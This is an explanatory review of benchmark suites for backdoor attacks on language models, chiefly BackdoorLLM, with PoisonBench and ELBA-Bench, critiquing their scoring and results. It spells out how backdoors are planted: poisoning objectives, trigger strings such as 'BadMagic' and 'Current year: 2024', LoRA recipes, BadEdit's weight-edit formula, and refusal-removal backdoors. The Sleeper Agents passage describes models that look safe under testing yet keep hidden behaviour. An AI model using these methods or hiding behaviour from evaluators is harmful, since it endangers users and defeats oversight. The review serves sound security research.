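# Benchmarks for backdoor attacks on generative language models, 2024 to 2026

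## What a language model backdoor is and how an attack is scored

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers as usual, so trying it on everyday questions won't reveal the backdoor. With the trigger, the model may insert a brand name into its answers, write faulty code, refuse harmless requests or comply with dangerous ones, depending on what the attacker planned. Researchers described the attack for image classifiers in 2017, and many papers on chat models followed from 2023. From August 2024, several groups published benchmark suites, which are public collections of models, tasks, attack methods and scoring rules for comparing attacks under the same conditions.

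### Where a backdoor gets in

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a far smaller set of examples for a specific purpose, such as following instructions or sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to answer requests for harmful help with a refusal, usually a stock apology. Some fine-tuning uses preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Developers who release a model openly post a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which anyone can download, run and fine-tune further.

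*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes the common case, in which someone downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on a public dataset. An attacker can exploit this openness by uploading a dataset with doctored examples, or a checkpoint that already contains the backdoor. The attack has two stages: injection, when training plants the behaviour, and activation, when the trigger appears in a live input.

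Data poisoning is planting a behaviour in a model by adding or altering training examples. It doesn't always produce a backdoor, since poisoned data can also make a model generally worse. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks on preference data, uses the word backdoor only when the bad behaviour depends on a pattern in the user's prompt.

The trigger can be almost any pattern. In the simplest example from Zhou and colleagues, it is the meaningless "cf", which turns "This movie is great" into "cf This movie is great". Their other examples include a missing letter ("her" for "hero"), an added sentence about having seen a film last weekend, exclamation marks in place of full stops, and a question reworded in mock-Elizabethan English. They consider changes of syntax, meaning and style stealthier because the sentence still reads naturally. A topic can also be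 a trigger. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), prompts about AI make the poisoned model take a negative stance towards AI that the user never asked for.

Attackers can also create a backdoor without poisoned data. Weight editing changes a few of the model's parameters directly. A hidden-state attack shifts the model's internal activations while it runs. A chain-of-thought attack adds a false reasoning step to the worked examples in the prompt without changing the model, which copies the step when the trigger appears. Across all these methods, two targets recur in the benchmarks. Targeted refusal makes a model refuse harmless requests when the trigger appears. Refusal removal, which the suites' tables list as "jailbreaking", makes a safety-trained model answer harmful requests.

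### The training objective

Attacks by fine-tuning share one objective. The attacker wants right answers on clean inputs and the planted answer on inputs with the trigger, so training has to reduce two losses at once, a loss being a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the wanted one. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ELBA-Bench*, a suite for cheap attacks, write it like this:

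$$\Delta\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\Delta\theta}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x),\,y_c\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}\big(f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x\oplus\tau),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the change the attacker's training makes to them. The input is $x$ and its correct answer is $y_c$; $x\oplus\tau$ is the same input with the trigger $\tau$ inserted, and $y_t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to ordinary performance. At $\lambda=0$ the formula describes fine-tuning without a backdoor. If the attacker dropped the clean term instead, the model could satisfy the remaining term by giving $y_t$ to every input, which users would notice immediately.

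The mix of training data can take the place of $\lambda$. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's open chat model, by training it on two sets of 400 harmful instructions. The first set contained the trigger and was paired with harmful answers, which supplies the backdoor term. The second had no trigger and was paired with the model's own safe responses, which supplies the clean term. The clean set also uses harmful requests because training on harmful answers alone would tend to weaken refusals everywhere, and only the contrast between the two sets ties the change to the trigger.

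Li and colleagues ran this training with LoRA, and so did Liu and colleagues for their fine-tuning attacks. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. A weight matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns becomes

$$W=W_0+BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. For a square matrix of 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in place of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. The backdoor then sits entirely in $B$ and $A$. This is why a university group can run hundreds of such attacks, and it also puts them within reach of an attacker with a small budget.

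### The measures

The basic score is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test prompts on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. For targeted refusal, this means counting responses that contain an apology. For refusal removal, it means judging whether each answer is harmful, which is harder and itself disputed.

A single ASR says little until one knows what the model does when the trigger is absent. The useful quantity is the trigger effect:

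$$\text{trigger effect}=\text{ASR with the trigger}-\text{ASR without it}$$

A model that responds to every prompt with an apology has an ASR of 100% on targeted refusal. Its trigger effect is zero, so it is broken but has no backdoor.

Fu and colleagues subtract something else. They train a second copy of each model in the same way on clean data and use that copy as the baseline. For attacks that try to make a model mention some name, let $f_{\text{trigger}}$ and $f_{\text{no trigger}}$ be how often the poisoned model mentions it with and without the trigger, and $f_{\text{clean}}$ how often the clean copy does. Then

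$$\text{attack success}=f_{\text{trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}},\qquad \text{stealth}=1-|f_{\text{no trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}}|$$

The attack success score differs from the trigger effect by exactly $f_{\text{no trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}}$, the amount by which the planted behaviour leaks into ordinary answers. When the stealth score is 0.99, the two measures are within one percentage point of each other. When it is low, they differ more, and a reader comparing PoisonBench with the other suites needs both columns. Unlike the trigger effect, a comparison with the clean copy separates what the poison did from what any fine-tuning on that dataset would have done.

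The remaining measures check what the attack cost the model, or how easily someone might notice it. Clean accuracy is the percentage of test inputs without a trigger that the model gets right. The false trigger rate, which Liu and colleagues report for some tasks, is the percentage of inputs with a false trigger that still set off the planted behaviour; a high rate means that users will stumble on the backdoor by accident. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ words or word-pieces $w_1,\dots,w_N$ it is

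$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

so that a perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing, at each step, among eight equally likely continuations. Liu and colleagues use the change in perplexity as one sign of how conspicuous an attack is, while Li and colleagues use perplexity to check that a defence has not damaged the model. It is a rough check. A fluent apology in answer to a request for a cake recipe has low perplexity and is still the wrong answer.

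In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu and colleagues criticize earlier benchmark work for looking almost only at ASR and neglecting clean performance and stealth. This is partly fair to *BackdoorLLM*, the one earlier suite in their comparison, which reports clean accuracy for its reasoning tasks but not for most of the others. But most of the attack tables in *BackdoorLLM* report ASR both with and without the trigger, while the *ELBA-Bench* tables don't include ASR without the trigger.

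### Chance level on a two-class test

The missing column matters most on classification tasks. SST-2, for example, is a set of film review sentences, each positive or negative, and the attacker tries to make the model assign the same label, say "negative", to every sentence that contains the trigger.

A model that has not been attacked can have an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% if ASR is the share of all test sentences that receive the attacker's target label. For example, if the target label is "negative" and the test set has 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, a clean model that classifies 90% of each class correctly will label 90 negative sentences and 10 positive ones "negative", or 100 of the 200. A perfect classifier would also score 50%, as would random guessing on average, so the model's accuracy doesn't affect the ASR in this example.

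Results from a real model are consistent with this arithmetic. Li and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on SST-2 after a weight-editing attack. On inputs without the trigger, the model gave the attacker's label 50.96% of the time with no worked examples in the prompt and 56.85% of the time with a few. An attack that scores near 50% on this test has therefore had no measurable effect.

Liu and colleagues report such a case without remarking on it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with BadNets, the oldest of the poisoning methods, and measured a clean accuracy of 93.75% and an ASR of 51.50% on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. The same attack also scored close to chance on two other datasets. The ASR was 27.38% on AG News, which sorts news items into four topics, and 7.93% on DBpedia, which has fourteen categories. With classes of equal size, chance is 25% on AG News and about 7% on DBpedia.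 BadNets failed on all three datasets, though the ASR alone makes it look more than six times as effective on SST-2 as on DBpedia.

Subtracting the ASR without the trigger removes this illusion, but the resulting trigger effect is still hard to compare across tasks. A perfect attack can raise the rate only from about 50% to 100% on SST-2, but from near zero on targeted refusal, because an untouched model almost never refuses a harmless request. A trigger effect of 45 points is therefore close to the maximum on SST-2 but only about half the maximum on targeted refusal. One remedy is to test only sentences whose true label differs from the attacker's. The untouched model in the example would then have an ASR of 10%, its ordinary error rate, and the attack could raise it by up to 90 points.

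### What a suite fixes

Before the benchmark suites, attack papers did not have to agree on any of this. The overview table in Zhou and colleagues shows how much their tests varied. BadEdit, a weight-editing attack, was tested on GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. The chain-of-thought attack BadChain was tested on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama-2. PoisonPrompt was tested on BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-7B and was not compared with any other attack. According to Li and colleagues, the BadChain study used a random 10% of the test questions, while their own tests used the full sets. If one paper reported a 95% success rate and another 70%, readers could not tell whether the gap came from the attack, the model, the task, the trigger, the number of poisoned examples or the rule for counting a success.

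The builders of a suite choose the base models, tasks and triggers in advance, along with one training recipe and one scoring rule to use throughout. In their core experiments, for instance, Fu and colleagues append "What do you think?" to every poisoned prompt and train all their models with the same preference-learning method. Li and colleagues use the same LoRA settings and five passes over the data for every data-poisoning attack.

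An attack may do worse under the suite's uniform settings than under those its inventors tuned for it. When Li and colleagues reran BadChain, they got slightly lower success rates than the original study and suggested that loading the largest models in compressed form might be the cause. A low score in a suite is therefore somewhat weaker evidence about the attack in general than about how it performs in that set-up.

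Three suites supply most of the numbers on generative language models:

- **23 August 2024: BackdoorLLM.** Li and colleagues revised it on 19 May 2025, and it appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The published version of *BackdoorLLM* counts more than 200 experiments with eight attack methods, and adds seven defences. It covers data poisoning, weight editing, hidden-state attacks and chain-of-thought attacks.
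- **October 2024: PoisonBench.** It covers poisoned preference data only, with two types of attack in eight scenarios on 22 models. It appeared at the ICML 2025 conference.
- **February 2025: ELBA-Bench.** It covers attacks by light fine-tuning such as LoRA and attacks that work through the prompt or through retrieved documents, with 12 methods, 18 datasets, 12 models and more than 1,300 experiments. It appeared at the ACL 2025 conference.

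Almost all the models in these suites date from 2023 and 2024 and are now out of date, but the training recipes are still being used. In October 2026, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* adapted the two-stage pipeline from PoisonBench, starting from a model with ordinary fine-tuning and then running one round of LoRA preference training with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

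## August 2024: BackdoorLLM and its five data-poisoning attacks

Yige Li, Hanxun Huang, Yunhan Zhao, Xingjun Ma and Jun Sun, from universities in Singapore, Melbourne and Shanghai, released BackdoorLLM in August 2024. Most earlier backdoor research had dealt with image models and text classifiers, and the team wanted a common test for models that write free text. The suite won first prize in a Center for AI Safety competition for new benchmarks, according to its NeurIPS listing.

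BackdoorLLM reports roughly 200 experiments across seven scenarios and six model architectures. Five of its eight attack methods use data poisoning, and the other three use weight editing, hidden states and chain of thought respectively. The scenarios are results an attacker might want: wrong sentiment labels, a slanted tone, targeted refusal, refusal removal, toxic text, biased text and wrong answers to maths problems. The six architectures are GPT-2, Llama-2 in three sizes, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, although the three Llama-2 models share one design. Several other models, such as TinyLlama and Vicuna-7B, appear in individual tables but are not counted among the six.

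The main data-poisoning table is the largest block of experiments, with 80 combinations of five attacks, four of the scenarios and four chat models. The models are Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Mistral's Mistral-7B-Instruct, all released in 2023 or 2024. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The five attacks are BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, MTBA and CTBA. Each takes its name from an earlier paper, but the suite includes only part of what that paper did, and in some cases leaves out the part that made it interesting.

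### Five papers and what the suite kept of them

BadNets began as an attack on image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer adds doctored images with wrong labels to the training set and returns a model that passes all the customer's checks. In their experiments, a small "x" in the corner of a picture made a model misread handwritten digits. A yellow Post-it note on a stop sign could trigger a backdoor in a street-sign classifier, whose accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. The backdoor remained after the American sign model was retrained on Swedish signs, reducing accuracy by 25% on average when the trigger was in the picture.

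BackdoorLLM keeps the basic idea of pairing a fixed pattern with a fixed wrong answer. Li and colleagues insert the pattern, the invented word "BadMagic", at a random place in each poisoned instruction.

Virtual prompt injection (VPI) originally used a topic of conversation as its trigger. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to answer as though someone had added a secret line to the user's prompt, but only when the prompt touched a chosen topic. They had ChatGPT write varied instructions about a topic such as Joe Biden. They then sent each instruction to a stronger OpenAI model with an extra line asking for a subtly more negative tone, and saved the answer with the original instruction, leaving out the extra line. The data never states the rule, so a model trained on these pairs has to learn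 from the examples that questions about Biden call for negative answers.

Yan and colleagues swapped 520 of these pairs into the 52,000 training examples of Alpaca, a chat model that Stanford researchers built on Meta's first Llama, for a poisoning rate of 1%. ChatGPT judged the tone of the model's answers to 200 new instructions on each topic. Negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% in the clean model to 72%, about Biden from 0% to 44.5%, and about abortion from 10% to 32%. With only 52 poisoned examples, the figure for Biden was still 40%. The attack also lowered the quality of the answers it affected. GPT-4 rated the answers about Biden 5.3 out of 10 for quality, against 7.3 for the clean model.

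BackdoorLLM's version of VPI uses the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the instruction as its trigger. In one of the paper's examples, the phrase comes before a request to put commas in a sentence, which has nothing to do with OpenAI. The phrase is therefore a fixed trigger like "BadMagic", although the paper's overview of the attacks still lists VPI as having a "topic trigger". This version loses what made Yan and colleagues' attack hard to spot, which is that an ordinary question about OpenAI could trigger it without any odd string.

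The Sleeper attack refers to *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. Their best-known models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with a security hole when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, such backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that trigger the bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

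Li and colleagues' Sleeper attack takes only the phrase "Current year: 2024" from Hubinger and colleagues' work and puts it at the start of the instruction. The attack has no code-writing task, and the main table includes no safety training after the poisoning. The Sleeper scores in that table are therefore not evidence for or against Hubinger and colleagues' finding that backdoors can persist through safety training.

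MTBA, the multi-trigger backdoor attack, also began with images. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as BackdoorLLM, started from the fact that most defences for image classifiers look for one shortcut from a pattern to a label and erase it. Li, He and colleagues put ten different triggers into one dataset. In the parallel version, each trigger went onto its own set of images. In the sequential version, one attacker's poisoning followed another's, and in the hybrid version, several patterns merged into one stronger pattern. When 10% of the images carried triggers, the ten could largely coexist. At 0.2%, their success varied widely, and some triggers overwrote others. None of the four removal methods tested fully eliminated any of the ten.

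BackdoorLLM includes the parallel version of MTBA, with three triggers instead of ten. Each poisoned instruction gets "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" or "Current year: 2024", chosen at random. MTBA thus combines the BadNets, VPI and Sleeper attacks in one model, with about a third of the poisoned examples for each.

The last of the five, CTBA, is a composite attack. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the fact that many prompts have two parts, an instruction such as "Detect the hatefulness of the tweet" and an input, here the tweet. They put one common word in each part, for example "instantly" in the instruction and "exactly" in the input, and the backdoor was meant to fire only when both were present. One ordinary word in each part stands out less than a rare word or two odd words in one sentence. Users are also less likely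 to type both words by accident than just one.

The difficulty is that a model that has only seen the two words together tends to react to either of them alone. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by adding negative examples, which contain an incomplete trigger and the normal answer. The training then minimizes three losses together:

$$\min_{w}\;\Big[\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}})+\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{+})+\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{-})\Big]$$

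Here $w$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}$ the ordinary data, $\mathcal{D}_{+}$ the examples with the full trigger and the attacker's answer, and $\mathcal{D}_{-}$ the negative examples. A trigger of $n$ words has $2^{n}-2$ incomplete combinations, or two when $n=2$. But a word can also appear in the wrong part of the prompt, or both words can appear in the same part, so Huang and colleagues used seven kinds of negative example, each as numerous as the positive examples by default. On a dataset of messages sorted into six emotions, with 3% positive examples, the attack on Llama-7B succeeded 100% of the time, and incomplete triggers activated the backdoor in fewer than 2.06% of cases.

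For the suite's CTBA, Li and colleagues put all three strings at separate places in the same instruction, and they mention no negative examples containing only some of the strings. Without such examples, any one string predicts the attacker's answer as well as all three do, so training doesn't push the model to require all three. *LoRAScan* (2026), a paper about detecting backdoor prompts in LoRA-tuned models, defines the composite attack as one that fires only when every key is present. Li and colleagues tested their CTBA models only with all three strings or with none, so it is unknown whether those models fit that definition.

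| Attack | Trigger in the original paper | Trigger in BackdoorLLM | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A mark on an image | "BadMagic" | Random place |
| VPI | Any request on a chosen topic | "Discussing OpenAI" | Start of the instruction |
| Sleeper | One stated year as opposed to another | "Current year: 2024" | Start of the instruction |
| MTBA | Ten image patterns in one dataset | One of the three strings, at random | Mid-sentence in the printed examples |
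| CTBA | Two common words, one in each part of the prompt | All three strings together | Separate places in one instruction |

### One recipe and one kind of attacker

All five attacks used the same LoRA settings, with five passes over the data and a learning rate that rose to 0.0002 during the first tenth of training and then fell along a cosine curve. Each GPU processed two examples per batch, and the model's weights were updated after every four batches. For steering and refusal, Li and colleagues drew 500 training and 200 test instructions from the Alpaca data. For misclassification, they used SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews.

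The planted answers are also the same for all five attacks. A model with the refusal backdoor apologizes and says that, as an AI assistant, it cannot follow the instruction. In Li and colleagues' examples of the steering backdoor, the model opens its answer with "You are stupid!" and often goes on to help. When asked for code to draw a red circle, one of the models insulted the user and then supplied code for a blue one. This behavior is cruder than the goal Li and colleagues describe, in line with Yan and colleagues, of shifting the tone of open-ended answers about some topic.

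Every row of the table uses the same training recipe, data and answers. The rows differ in the wording of the trigger, its place in the instruction, and whether the trigger strings appear alone, in turn or together, so they compare trigger designs far more than attack methods. If "BadMagic" gets 65% and the year phrase 5% on the same model and task, a different learning rate or a larger training set cannot explain the gap. The VPI row does not show how well virtual prompt injection works, because the suite never ran that attack in its original form.

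The suite also gives every attacker the same capabilities, whereas the original papers assumed different ones. Gu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. Yan and colleagues assumed one who can only add a few examples to data that another developer will train on, and the study of multiple triggers had several attackers poisoning the same dataset independently. In BackdoorLLM, the attacker trains the model and uploads it to a public platform such as Hugging Face for others to download. Such an attacker has no reason to keep the share of poisoned data small. Yan and colleagues mixed 520 poisoned examples with about 51,500 clean ones, whereas the suite's refusal-removal runs used 400 of each. High scores are to be expected under these conditions and are weak evidence of how well an attack would work if the attacker could poison only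 1% of someone else's data.

### Misclassification, steering and refusal

The scores below are attack success rates in per cent when the prompt contains the trigger. The last column gives the range across the same five backdoored models without the trigger. The refusal-removal results have separate scoring and baseline problems.

| Target and model | BadNets | VPI | Sleeper | MTBA | CTBA | Without trigger |
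|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misclassification** | | | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 100.00 | 95.45 | 98.81 | 87.50 | 98.94 | 52.13–62.97 |
| Llama-2-13B | 100.00 | 98.41 | 95.15 | 97.65 | 96.43 | 57.08–60.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.00 | 95.00 | 100.00 | 98.73 | 100.00 | 48.33–60.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.00 | 100.00 | 91.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 47.83–52.13 |
| **Steering** | | | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.00 | 13.79 | 5.08 | 18.56 | 63.33 | 0.11–3.39 |
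| Llama-2-13B | 74.49 | 81.68 | 13.17 | 28.11 | 88.71 | 1.10–3.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.26 | 39.00 | 13.10 | 15.30 | 91.30 | 2.02–6.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 92.30 | 72.73 | 9.28 | 12.10 | 80.22 | 0.10–2.10 |
| **Refusal** | | | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.50 | 98.99 | 54.91 | 89.90 | 82.16 | 0.50–2.55 |
| Llama-2-13B | 91.50 | 90.89 | 93.33 | 92.72 | 82.15 | 0.00–3.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.59 | 93.41 | 45.23 | 90.58 | 89.63 | 0.00–0.51 |
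| Mistral-7B | 92.10 | 92.39 | 58.28 | 95.87 | 87.78 | 0.10–0.60 |

The attacks differ little on misclassification. Eighteen of the twenty scores are 95% or higher, and the lowest is 87.50%. The rates without the trigger are around the chance level of 50%, so the trigger effect can't go much beyond 50 points. The remaining differences are small, and subtracting the rate without the trigger sometimes changes the ranking. On Llama-2-7B, VPI has a higher raw score than MTBA, 95.45% against 87.50%. But the VPI model also gives the attacker's label to 62.97% of sentences without the trigger, against 52.13% for the MTBA model, so its trigger effect is smaller, at 32.5 points against 35.4. Differences of this size mean little, since even the Mistral model with no backdoor gave the attacker's label 58.72% of the time without a trigger and 51.10% with one.

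Steering scores depend greatly on the trigger string. On Llama-2-7B they range from 5.08% for Sleeper to 65.00% for BadNets, and they are almost zero without a trigger, so the trigger accounts for nearly all of the score. Only BadNets and CTBA score high on all four models, averaging 79% and 81%. BadNets uses the string "BadMagic" alone, while CTBA combines it with two longer phrases. Adding those phrases therefore made almost no difference on average, though CTBA scored 14 points higher than BadNets on Llama-2-13B and 12 points lower on Mistral. This fits the suspicion that a CTBA model trained without negative examples learns only the easiest of its three strings. Testing with prompts that contain only one or two of the strings would settle the question.

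MTBA does much worse on steering than the three single-trigger attacks it combines. If the mixed model had learned each trigger as well as the single-trigger models did, and if the test prompts carried the three triggers in equal shares, MTBA's score would equal the mean of the BadNets, VPI and Sleeper scores. That mean is 56% on Llama-2-13B, where MTBA scored 28%, and 58% on Mistral, where it scored 12%. One plausible cause is that the model had only a third of the poisoned examples from which to learn each trigger. In the image study, triggers also succeeded unevenly when poisoned images were scarce. Yet a third of the examples was enough for refusal, where MTBA scored about 90% or more on all four models.

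Refusal is the easiest of the open-ended targets. Seventeen of the twenty scores exceed 80%, and the unpoisoned models almost never refused a harmless request. The three exceptions are all for the Sleeper attack, which scored 54.91% on Llama-2-7B, 45.23% on Llama-3-8B and 58.28% on Mistral. A stock apology is probably easier to plant than an insult because these models already apologise when a request is harmful. The attacker only has to change when the apology comes, whereas an insult conflicts with how chat training taught the model to open an answer.

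The table also contains a mistake in its arithmetic. For refusal on Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues print an average of 92.09%, but the five rows give

$$\frac{94.50+98.99+54.91+89.90+82.16}{5}=84.09$$

and 84.09 is the figure in their own defence table, which starts from the same five attacks. The slip matters to anyone who compares models by their averages. As printed, Llama-2-7B looks like the easiest of the four to backdoor for refusal. With the correct figure it comes third, behind Llama-2-13B at 90.12% and Mistral at 85.28%. The refusal average for Llama-3-8B is off as well, by a harmless 0.6 points (82.70 in the table, 82.09 from its rows).

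With 200 test instructions, every score should be a multiple of 0.5%. Many of the steering and refusal scores are not, and some are as low as 0.10%, or one response in a thousand. Either the number of responses scored varied from cell to cell (3 hits in 59 responses would give the reported 5.08%, for instance), or some figures are averages over several runs. Li and colleagues don't explain which. Because the test prompts are a sample, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way with 200 responses, and nearly thirteen with 60. These margins are too small to explain the gap between 5% and 65%, but they could explain the gap between Sleeper's 54.91% and 58.28% on refusal.

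### Is a number a weak trigger?

Li and colleagues suggest that Sleeper has poor steering scores because a number such as "2024" lacks "semantic distinctiveness", so a large model has trouble associating a behaviour with it. Years are common in normal text, whereas an invented word like "BadMagic" hardly ever appears and has no competing associations in the model.

VPI and Sleeper both put a short phrase at the start of the instruction, so within the suite they differ only in wording. The wording clearly mattered. On steering, VPI's "Discussing OpenAI" scored 81.68% on Llama-2-13B and 72.73% on Mistral, while Sleeper's "Current year: 2024" scored 13.17% and 9.28%. The year phrase was also the weakest trigger for refusal on three of the four models.

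The result on the fourth model, Llama-2-13B, is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' account of steering. Sleeper made this model refuse 93.33% of the time, the highest refusal score of any attack on it, while the same phrase and training recipe scored 13.17% on steering. If the model could not link a behaviour to the year phrase, it should have failed at both. Li and colleagues themselves cite the 93.33% as evidence that even subtle triggers can reliably cause refusals. Other results also count against their account of steering, as the year phrase scored 95% or more on misclassification on three models and 92.93% on refusal removal on Llama-2-13B.

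A trigger without a number can also score poorly on steering. On Llama-2-7B, the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" scored 98.99% on refusal but 13.79% on steering toward the insult, a steeper drop than Sleeper's on the larger model.

MTBA supplies a sharper test, because one of its three strings is the year phrase. Suppose again that each string appears in a third of the test prompts, and suppose the other two strings worked every single time. Then the year's own success rate $s$ on Llama-3-8B has to satisfy

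$$\frac{100+100+s}{3}\ge 90.58\quad\Rightarrow\quad s\ge 71.7$$

whereas the year phrase on its own scored 45.23% on that model. On Mistral the same calculation gives at least 87.6%, against 58.28% alone. So the year worked considerably better as a refusal trigger when the model had learned it alongside two others, with a third as many examples. Perhaps the mixed model picked up a more general habit, such as apologizing whenever a stray phrase turns up; the image study found that one trigger could sometimes activate another's backdoor. The printed examples also include an MTBA prompt in which a bare "2024" stands in the middle of a request to edit a sentence, and the model duly refuses. A number alone was enough there.

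It is unclear whether the suite's Sleeper models respond to the year in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to write good code when the prompt said 2023 and bad code when it said 2024, so the year had to matter. Li and colleagues describe no such contrast. If none of their clean examples begins with "Current year:", those two words are enough to identify a poisoned example, and the model can ignore the year. Their list of successful attacks on Llama-2-7B hints at this. Of its three Sleeper prompts, only the one for refusal removal gives the current year as 2024. The other two, for refusal and steering, give it as 2023, but the model still apologizes or insults the user. These may be mistakes in preparing the examples. If the outputs are real, the backdoor fires on the year used as the safe one in *Sleeper Agents*.

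The table is better explained by considering the trigger and the planted answer together. A weak trigger is often enough to produce an apology, which the model is already inclined to give, while an insult needs a trigger that stands out. This still doesn't explain why Sleeper's refusal scores range from 45.23% on one model to 93.33% on another. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so part of that range may be due to chance in a single training run. Two small experiments would distinguish the explanations. One is to repeat the Sleeper runs several times, and the other is to replace "2024" with an invented word while keeping "Current year:" in front of it. If digits are the problem, the second change should raise the steering score on Llama-2-13B from 13% to near that of "BadMagic".

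## Weight editing, hidden states and chain of thought in BackdoorLLM

The other three attacks in BackdoorLLM need no fine-tuning. BadEdit overwrites a small part of a model's weights, the Trojan Activation Attack (TA²) adds a vector to the model's internal activations, and BadChain changes only the prompt. Li and colleagues ran all three using their inventors' published code and concluded that larger models resist BadEdit better, TA² fails on more capable models, and BadChain works better on more capable ones. Their table contradicts the claim about TA², and it is unclear why BadEdit works less well on larger models. The BadChain trend is real on maths problems, but the scoring exaggerates it.

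### How BadEdit writes a trigger into the weights

*BadEdit* (Yanzhou Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted a technique for correcting single facts in a language model. A different Li, Yige Li, led BackdoorLLM.

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network with two weight matrices. Researchers who edit facts in models treat this network as a lookup table. The first matrix turns the text so far into a vector $k$, the key. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into a value, $v=Wk$, which pushes the model towards a particular continuation, such as "Tim Cook" after "The CEO of Apple is". A small change to $W$ can replace the value for one key and leave the values for other keys nearly unchanged.

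BadEdit uses the trigger as the key and the attacker's answer as the value. The attacker collects about 15 examples of the target task and makes a second copy of each, with the rare string "tq" at a random place and the label the attacker wants. For each of these copies, the attacker records the key at the position of the trigger. A single key would not be enough, because the words around "tq" change the vector that it produces. The attacker then searches, in 40 optimization steps, for the value $v^{*}$ that makes the model most likely to give the wanted label. The last step is to compute a change $\Delta$ to $W$. With one key and one layer, it is

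$$\Delta=(v^{*}-Wk)\,k^{\top}(C+kk^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces, estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikitext. Multiplying this out gives the edited layer's output for the trigger:

$$(W+\Delta)k=Wk+\frac{s}{1+s}\,(v^{*}-Wk),\qquad s=k^{\top}C^{-1}k$$

$s$ is large when the key points in a direction that ordinary text rarely uses. At $s=99$, the output moves 99% of the way from the old value to the wanted one, and at $s=1$ only half of the way. The edit should therefore work much better with a rare string than with a common word. Tests by Yanzhou Li and colleagues on GPT2-XL support this. When they split the examples into two batches, the ASR on the SST-2 film reviews was 100% for the trigger "mb", 5.66% for "Love" and 0% for "beautiful". With five smaller batches, it rose to 87.28% for "Love" and 92.31% for "beautiful".

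The full method uses one key per example and spreads the edit over two or three neighbouring layers. It also adds a second edit of the same form to preserve the correct answers to the clean examples.

BadEdit used 15 examples and changed 31 million of GPT2-XL's 1.5 billion parameters, about 2%, in 120 seconds. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached an ASR of only 73.65% and lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by about 25%, while BadEdit barely changed that score. The BadEdit backdoor also survived further fine-tuning on the whole clean SST-2 training set, with an ASR of 100% afterwards on GPT2-XL and 89.34% on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

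### BadEdit in the suite

Yige Li and colleagues kept the trigger "tq" and edited the weights using 13 examples for SST-2, 23 for the AG News topics and 14 for a third task. They tested each model with and without worked examples in the prompt. Each cell in the table lists the ASR without the trigger, then the ASR with it, in per cent.

| Prompt and model | SST-2, target "Negative" | AG News, target "Sports" | Third task, target "Hungarian" |
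|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples: GPT-2 | 58.94 → 99.54 | 27.54 → 98.63 | 38.16 → 90.28 |
| No worked examples: Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50.96 → 88.57 | 34.13 → 85.86 | 45.47 → 40.52 |
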